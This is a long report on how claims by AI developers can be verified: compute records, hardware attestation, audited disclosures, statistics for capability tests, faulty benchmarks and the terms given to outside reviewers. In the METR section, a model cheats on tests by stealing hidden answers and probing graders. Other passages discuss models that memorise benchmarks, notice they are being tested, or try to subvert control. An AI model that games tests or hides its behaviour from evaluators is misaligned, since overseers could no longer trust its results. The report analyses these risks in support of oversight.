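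The developer would also have to let the reviewer use its weights, code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, write that nobody can currently make verifiable claims about how they trained a model without giving full access to it. One way to protect these secrets is to run the check in a secure environment that releases only the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an environment that reports results in an agreed format, which might state that 299 of 300 segments matched and give the number of the one that didn't. Developers already know how to resume training from a saved copy, so an auditor could probably try re-running segments on the developer's premises now. A version that works against a determined cheat will take longer to develop. Baker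 and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved research problems.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, could eventually replace some re-running. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and each proof took about 17 seconds to check. Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A developer that proved one in every thousand requests would therefore need roughly 7 to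 9 per cent more compute for inference.

FlashProve has a more basic limitation. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team used a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. When they scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers or accept a looser check that proves less. FlashProve would help a customer who suspects a company has substituted a cheaper model, but it does not show how much compute was used to train the model or how many chips the company has.

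### Taps, sensors and attestation

A network tap copies the data that passes between chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange results, so a tap can provide a record of the work that doesn't depend on the developer's logs. If the developer has reported a training run as running models for customers, the traffic may reveal the mismatch. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to confirm from the traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared workload.

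A tap could also copy almost everything the developer wants to protect. The system overview proposes keeping the copied data in a secure environment and limiting how much equipment the two sides need to trust. Both sides could inspect a few simple analogue parts. For everything digital, they would rely on repeated calculations, cross-checked results and physical monitoring.

Power sensors reveal less. In the approach Baker and colleagues describe, reviewers first re-run declared workloads to confirm that the declarations are accurate. They then check whether those workloads account for all the computing that the sensors suggest took place. This requires predicting how fast a workload should run on a particular set of chips and how much power it should draw, which is another unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a workload that a state was trying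 to disguise. Temporary access to the code might help, because reviewers could record the power use of workloads they had already identified.

The technology is still in small trials. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan by Lucid Computing, which develops such tools, describes a demonstration on 16 H100s that includes a method of estimating compute from power use. The training run in the dispute used 750 times as many chips.

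A simpler option is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but they would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the site, but not the developer's code. The drawback for the developer is that it could no longer use those chips for large training runs.

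With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about its own work, using a secret key stored inside it. Anyone can check which chip signed the statement and whether somebody altered it afterwards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. These processors could combine their records to show that a training run used less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. They could also show that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips. If someone tampered with an enclosure, the device would erase its key.

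Attestation might therefore provide the most precise evidence while revealing the least about the model. But it covers only chips that have the device, so the reviewer would still need to count the others. It also gives outsiders a presence inside the developer's most important equipment. Petrie and colleagues note that the device could also block forbidden work, and Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of that power.

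Some chips already have security features that support limited forms of attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers, discusses possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism it covers. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the separate device in less than two years. That time has passed, and in December 2026 David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were still not ready. The author is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for the research, but Lucid Computing's 16-chip plan also suggests that the tools are not ready.

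### Audited disclosures and the 6 per cent estimate

Companies could start with the records they already have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI progress by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and the disclosures would show whether a company had done so.

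The company would first log every workload. For a research job, the log would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output would later be used for training. It would also include the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping it.

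Next, the company would convert its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify each workload using both AI and human judgement. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define precisely. For example, a new method of finding errors in a model's reasoning could help researchers both monitor the model and train a better one.

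The company would then publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. In one example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute, and 2 per cent goes to customer requests that the company later uses for training. Serving other customers takes 19 per cent, safeguards 4 per cent and other research 4 per cent, while 7 per cent is idle. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as not improving capabilities.

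Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to make their figures look better. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure, but this is a projection for a proposed system, and no one has measured the error rate in practice. In the version posted to the AI Futures Project's blog a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

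The total error has to include missing chips, wrong conversions between chip types, misclassified work and sampling uncertainty. If each of these could change the result by 3 percentage points, random and independent errors would typically combine to 6 points (the square root of 4 × 3²), while errors that all made the company look better would add up to 12. A company trying to satisfy a limit would tend to make errors in its own favour, so the estimate should not assume that errors cancel out. Dean and Larsen also list deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, but there is little data for estimating how often either would occur.

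Of these errors, only sampling error is easy to calculate. If an auditor examined 30 random projects and all were correctly classified, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 9.5 per cent of the compute in that category was misclassified. Bringing this below 6 per cent would require 49 projects without an error. But in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, the whole category is only 11 per cent of compute, so even a 9.5 per cent error in it would change the overall result by about 1 percentage point. Missing chips and disputes about the definition could easily matter more, and a larger sample would not fix either.

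Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the claim. Larsen and Dean suggest limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute, which they roughly estimate would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI systems by a year. If a company reports 15 per cent and the error is 6 per cent of that figure, the true share could be 15.9 per cent, which hardly matters. If the error is 6 percentage points, the true share could be 21 per cent, and the company could be doing 40 per cent more of this research than the limit allows.

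The same error would be far too large to support a claim that no big training run took place. For the developer with 50,000 chips, 6 per cent of a quarter's capacity is enough for about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU threshold. For a developer with a million such chips, the same share is enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above California's threshold. An audited disclosure could therefore be useful evidence that a company had moved most of its compute away from research, but it would not show that the company had stopped training large models.

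### What companies and rival states would need

An auditor could probably verify most of a company's claims about declared work with invoices, cloud bills, scheduler logs, a site visit and a modest number of re-runs. The auditor can also compare records from different companies and interview employees, and a contract can protect the secrets the auditor sees. A company that lies may also have to deceive its suppliers, investors and staff. Dean and Larsen would make lying riskier by putting the figures into documents, such as financial reports, where false statements carry legal liability. Like a financial audit, this kind of evidence would not rule out a well-organised fraud.

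Rival states cannot rely on the same protections. A government could order a company to falsify its records, and it might also control the electricity supplier, the cloud provider and the courts. Each state would worry that the other had tampered with the chips or would use inspections to spy. Scher and Thiergart say that re-running computations would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information, and they call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If one failed, the others might still expose a violation.

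How much evidence states require is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. More inspections would have reduced that uncertainty but also given each side more opportunities to spy. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. The article predicts a similar problem with AI, because each additional check may expose valuable information, while protecting that information leaves more room for doubt.

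*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement between states can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. David (in Somerville) expects that, until better tools exist, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Some researchers would therefore begin with a simpler rule, under which monitored chips may only run approved models and may not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach, which could use zero-knowledge proofs or re-run a sample of the chips' work. She warns against putting all or most of the effort into it. Checking that training stays within an agreed limit is probably harder but would let some training continue.

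## Testing a capability claim

Records of chips and training runs can show how a developer made a model, but somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do. Suppose a developer advertises that its coding model "repairs 80 per cent of software faults", and a customer finds that it repairs far fewer. Both could be right, because the customer may have a different version of the model, or may have given it one attempt at each fault when the developer gave it four.

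*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure before they choose the tasks and write a protocol. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the steps in much the same order. Neither guide is binding, but two parties could write these steps into a contract.

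### What to fix before the test

The developer and the customer would need to agree on at least seven points.

| Point | What they might agree for the 80 per cent claim |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version released on 3 March, with the safeguards that customers get |
| Tasks | 100 faults, drawn at random from a pool that the developer has not seen |
| Harness | A named version of open-source software, with a code editor and no internet access |
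| Elicitation | The developer's recommended prompt, the highest reasoning setting and up to a million tokens per task |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Scoring | Success if the repaired program passes every hidden test, failure if the model breaks a rule of the task |
| Threshold | The claim fails if the whole 95 per cent interval lies below 80 per cent |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's new flagship model in September 2026, shows how much a model's results depend on how it is tested. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The released version is supposed to refuse such work, so the claim that Astra can write exploits may be true only of the model without those safeguards. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without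 seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. OpenAI also reports a model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort, and customers may not use the level that produced it.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how detailed a specification can be. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI publishes the full prompt and the code that runs the test. The model may run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, using listed versions of eight mathematical libraries. It must submit an answer after 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at a million. It earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. Another team with access to the problems, most of which are private, could repeat the test from this description.

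NAAIMES recommends identical scoring whenever evaluators compare models, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. They should probably make these adjustments on practice tasks, because a prompt tuned to the test tasks may produce a score that the model cannot match on other tasks. If another AI model does the grading, NAAIMES advises checking a sample of its grades against human judgement.

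After the first run, a second party should repeat the test from the written specification, without help from the first team. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, somebody made a mistake or the specification was incomplete.

### 74 successes in 100 tasks

Suppose the model repairs 74 of the 100 faults. The developer claimed 80 per cent, so the customer says the claim is false. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

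[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate (0.74), n is the number of tasks (100), and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 65 to 82 per cent, which includes 80 per cent, so the test has not refuted the claim. A model that repairs 80 per cent of such faults would score 74 or lower about 9 per cent of the time.

The test has not confirmed the claim either, since a model with a true rate of 70 per cent could easily score 74. With 100 tasks, any score from 73 to 87 would neither confirm nor refute the claim. The side with the burden of proof would then lose the dispute, whether that is a customer who must prove the claim false or a developer that must prove it true.

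A larger test gives a narrower interval. If the model repaired 740 of 1,000 faults, the interval would be about 71 to 77 per cent, and the customer would be right. The customer would need about 370 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shortfall if the model's true rate is 74 per cent. Repeating the test on 100 new tasks might not settle the dispute, because two honest testers could get results 12 percentage points apart by chance.

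The interval also depends on what the claim covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider class of similar questions. If the developer had claimed 80 per cent on these 100 faults, and the model gave the same answers every time, its score would be exactly 74 per cent and the claim would be false. The wider interval applies because the developer advertised a success rate for software faults in general. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider class. Running each question several times reduces the uncertainty, but a small set of questions may still be unusually easy or hard.

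All this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the faults customers have. A thousand faults from one company's website would give a narrow interval, but the result might be a poor guide to performance on another company's accounting system.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives Astra two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Both are best results on the same semi-private set of games, so a larger sample would not have settled the argument over Astra's score.

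The difference comes almost entirely from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

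OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness was a poor test of its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI uses the new settings in its own products and says they better match real use.

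ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats all providers alike. It also thinks a future AI with general, human-like intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports and labels both kinds of result.

Both arguments are reasonable, because the two scores are useful for different purposes. A customer who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own interface would learn more from the 99.9 per cent. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model would want both models tested on the same harness. A fair adjudicator could therefore accept both scores and ask which one the disputed claim was about. If a contract promised "at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" without naming a harness, the adjudicator would have to interpret it, perhaps by asking which harness ARC Prize treated as official when the parties signed.

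The adjudicator could be firmer about the widely repeated comparison between Astra and Sol, and could find it misleading even though both numbers were accurate. OpenAI's announcement listed Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, eight times Sol's score, so OpenAI had a strong claim without mixing the two harnesses.

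### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol also caused a dispute about scoring, this time without disagreement over the harness. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set out to measure Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and calculates the length of task that the model would complete half the time.

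Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass.

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

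Each of these rules could mislead. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a task it cheated on. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

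The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants reliable software should count cheating as failure, because it does not want a program that only appears to work. A regulator worried about hacking might treat a model's theft of hidden source code as evidence of a dangerous skill, regardless of how the theft affected the score.

A fair adjudicator could reject a developer's claim that Sol's time horizon was under four hours, since even METR's strictest rule gives an interval that starts at five. A claim of more than 200 hours would be unproven, because the only estimate above that level counts cheating as success and is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. For a claim of 24 hours, the adjudicator should probably say that the test did not measure it, since METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. The adjudicator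 could ask the parties to fix the bugs, state the rules more clearly and run the test again. They would need to word the rules carefully, because METR believes that prompts and task instructions affect how often a model cheats.

### Faulty tasks

The tasks themselves may also be wrong. In 2026, developers and researchers found large numbers of errors in three of the best-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | What they found |
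|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 coding problems) | 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently | Serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 public coding tasks) | All tasks with an automatic filter, then the 286 it flagged | 200 broken tasks in a review by AI agents and a researcher, 249 in a review by engineers |
| FrontierMath (350 mathematics problems) | The whole set, with AI assistance and then human review | Errors in 42 per cent, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed |

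OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found faults in 82 of the 138, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, and did not cover the remaining 362 problems. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. For example, one test required a function named exactly "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

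OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. An OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model reproduced from memory a setting described in a program's release notes. The hidden tests required this setting, but the problem did not mention it.

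OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct answers, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Engineers thought weak tests were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while an AI-assisted review put the share at 4.1 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

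In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. By June the figure had risen to 42 per cent. Parties to a dispute would also want to know that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Faulty tasks could reverse the result of the 80 per cent dispute. If 10 of the 100 tasks reject correct repairs, and the model failed all 10, removing them raises its score from 74 per cent to 82 per cent (74 out of 90). If five tasks instead accept bad repairs, and the model passed all five, removing them lowers its score to 73 per cent (69 out of 95). A developer has an obvious reason to look only for the first kind of fault. The audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that a model often failed, so it was much more likely to find tasks that were too strict than too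 lenient.

The parties should agree in advance on how to challenge a task. Whoever judges a challenge should not know whether the model passed, and should also check some of the tasks that neither side has challenged. The testers should then rescore every model in the comparison. New tasks reduce the risk that models have memorised the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

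### Why inability is harder to establish

One clean success can show that a model is able to do a task, but to show that it is unable to, the developer has to rule out success with any prompt, tool or number of attempts the claim allows.

Testers can use repeated failures to estimate an upper limit on a model's success rate under one set of conditions. If the model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, they can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. After 300 straight failures, the limit is about 1 per cent. But a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. For a task such as designing a nerve agent, a determined user might make far more attempts, although they would also need to recognise the one good answer.

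These limits apply only to the conditions tested. Before OpenAI changed the two settings, a tester could have run Sol repeatedly on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and become increasingly certain that it scored about 13 per cent. That evidence would have been sound, but the tester would have been wrong to conclude that Sol could not do much better. A model may also perform below its ability in a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators say they worry about models that recognise tests and change their behaviour.

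Developers can still make a useful claim about inability if they limit it to a stated amount of effort. For example, a developer could report that five specialists spent four weeks trying to get the model to complete a task, with further training and all the tools they wanted, and that it failed in all 300 final attempts. An adjudicator could decide whether the report was true and whether the effort was reasonable, given the resources an attacker could have. But the adjudicator could find only that the model did not succeed, and concluding that it cannot would still be a judgement.

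METR had to make this kind of judgement about Sol, for which it had no robust time horizon estimate. It concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible basis for an expert opinion, but it would be harder to defend in a dispute over OpenAI's own figures.

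### Attestable audits

A second party that wants to repeat a test faces a practical problem. Developers rarely hand over a model's weights, so the tester has to trust that the model answering the questions is the one the developer named. The developer, for its part, may suspect that the tester changed the tasks. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and hidden even from the computer's owner. The procedure has five steps:

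1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the tasks.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. Using hardware attestation, the chip signs a statement that identifies this software.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
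5. The chip signs a second statement, which links the result to hashes of the model, the code and the tasks. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tasks. If the developer later swaps in another model, the new model's hash will not match the one in the log. Customers could use the same method to confirm that a reply came from the tested model, if the developer also runs the model for them inside an enclave.

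Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit in memory. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, but most of the 48-fold difference from the GPU arose because the prototype could not use one. The prototype ran at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At that speed, a model that wrote the full million tokens FrontierMath allows would take more than six days on one problem.

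Schnabl and colleagues expected a version that runs on GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but they had not built one. The secure GPUs they considered could not be combined to run one model, which rules out the largest models. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though different settings explain part of the gap. If a developer has a compressed copy tested but sells the full model, the parties could dispute whether the score applies to both.

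Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Running the test on several companies' hardware would make a false result harder to produce but would also increase the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the tasks.

An attestable audit would help most when the parties disagree about what the testers ran. In the Astra case, it could have confirmed that both scores came from the same weights and recorded which harness produced each one. But it would have produced equally valid signatures for both scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, so the parties would still have had to agree on which harness the claim was about.

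## Access, independence and publication rights for reviewers

An attestable audit can prove which model a tester ran, and re-running a training segment can expose a false log entry, but both require the developer to grant access. A reviewer usually gets that access by signing a contract with the company it will examine, and the contract's terms largely determine how valuable the report is.

Suppose the developer that declared 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP hires a reviewer to check the figure. The contract gives the reviewer the scheduler logs from one data centre, interviews with two engineers, and the right to publish anything that isn't confidential. The reviewer could work carefully and honestly for a month and never learn of a second data centre. If the contract also treats compute figures as confidential, the reviewer couldn't publish the total it found.

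### What the contract has to settle

The parties have to agree which systems the reviewer may use, which employees it may question, whether anyone from the company listens in, and when the review takes place. In 2023 ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4. According to a passage reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, testers would need to experiment on the final version and do further training themselves to reach a reliable judgement. OpenAI still lets outsiders test early versions of its models before launch. But some evaluators argue that a check just before launch misses behaviour that appears during training or when the company's own staff use the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

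A report can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

Contracts need to word publication rights carefully. A right of approval lets the developer stop a whole report, while a right of redaction lets it remove only particular material, such as a customer's name. The two rights become almost the same if the contract defines "confidential" broadly. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes an existing contract that can bar a reviewer from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If confidential information includes everything the reviewer learned on site, the developer can remove all the evidence and leave only the conclusion.

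The contract should also state what happens when the two sides disagree. It might give the reviewer the right to complain publicly, withdraw, or refer the question to someone else. Who chooses and pays the reviewer affects how freely the reviewer uses any of its rights.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that reviewers would take trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the reviewers at work, and barring reviewers embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

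Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said its previous reviewers had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Instead of publishing all its safety evidence, the company offers reviewers access and lets them report their conclusions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). CNA describes three tiers.

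| Tier | Reviewer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | A narrow investigation, currently of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the reviewer can challenge redactions publicly |
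| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current one. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will also test models, on more limited terms than METR. Anthropic was still in talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

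Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new reviewers while they learn how its models work. This is understandable, since they may misread their findings. But it also makes a favourable report from a new reviewer weaker evidence, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

The METR terms go much further. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and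 details of model architecture. According to CNA, all three are off limits to METR, so the redactions would presumably cover material that METR came across by accident.

If the exclusion of model architecture covers the number of parameters, METR could not use the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens to check a compute claim, and would have to rely on records of chips and hours. METR and Anthropic might also disagree about whether METR could publish the result. Compute is not on the reported list of redactions, but Anthropic describes it as too sensitive to share publicly.

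METR can publicly object to a redaction and explain why, provided it does not reveal the redacted material, but Anthropic's decision still stands. Suppose METR reports that a safeguard failed and Anthropic removes the paragraph explaining how. Anthropic might say that the paragraph described the model's architecture, and METR might deny it. Nobody outside the two organisations would read the paragraph and settle the dispute, so the public would have to choose whom to believe.

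This dispute procedure has no outside judge and relies on the threat of public embarrassment. Anthropic has a reason to redact sparingly, since each public objection from a respected reviewer would raise suspicion. The procedure would work less well for an unknown reviewer, or for one that objected so often that readers stopped paying attention.

METR has tried to show readers how much the redactions matter in reports they cannot read in full. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to take METR's word for these assessments.

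Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank inspectors act for an authority with legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four reviewers in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the agreements to September's White House accord.

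| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, the company's monitoring systems |
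| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate and, in 2027, how their results affect decisions to release a model |

The agreements differ in how much freedom they give. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the one training run. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are more detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, publish two reports and assess four claims:

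1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

To check these, Apollo gets relevant code and training data, saved copies of models from different stages of training, and records of the rewards the models received. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only the models, periods and claims the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

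These limits probably matter little for checking the first claim, since the rewards and training data for a particular model are the right evidence for whether its training encouraged bad behaviour. The third claim is harder to verify because it is a claim that something did not happen. Even if Apollo looked through every record from the agreed period and found no attempt at subversion, there could have been one by a different model or in the month before.

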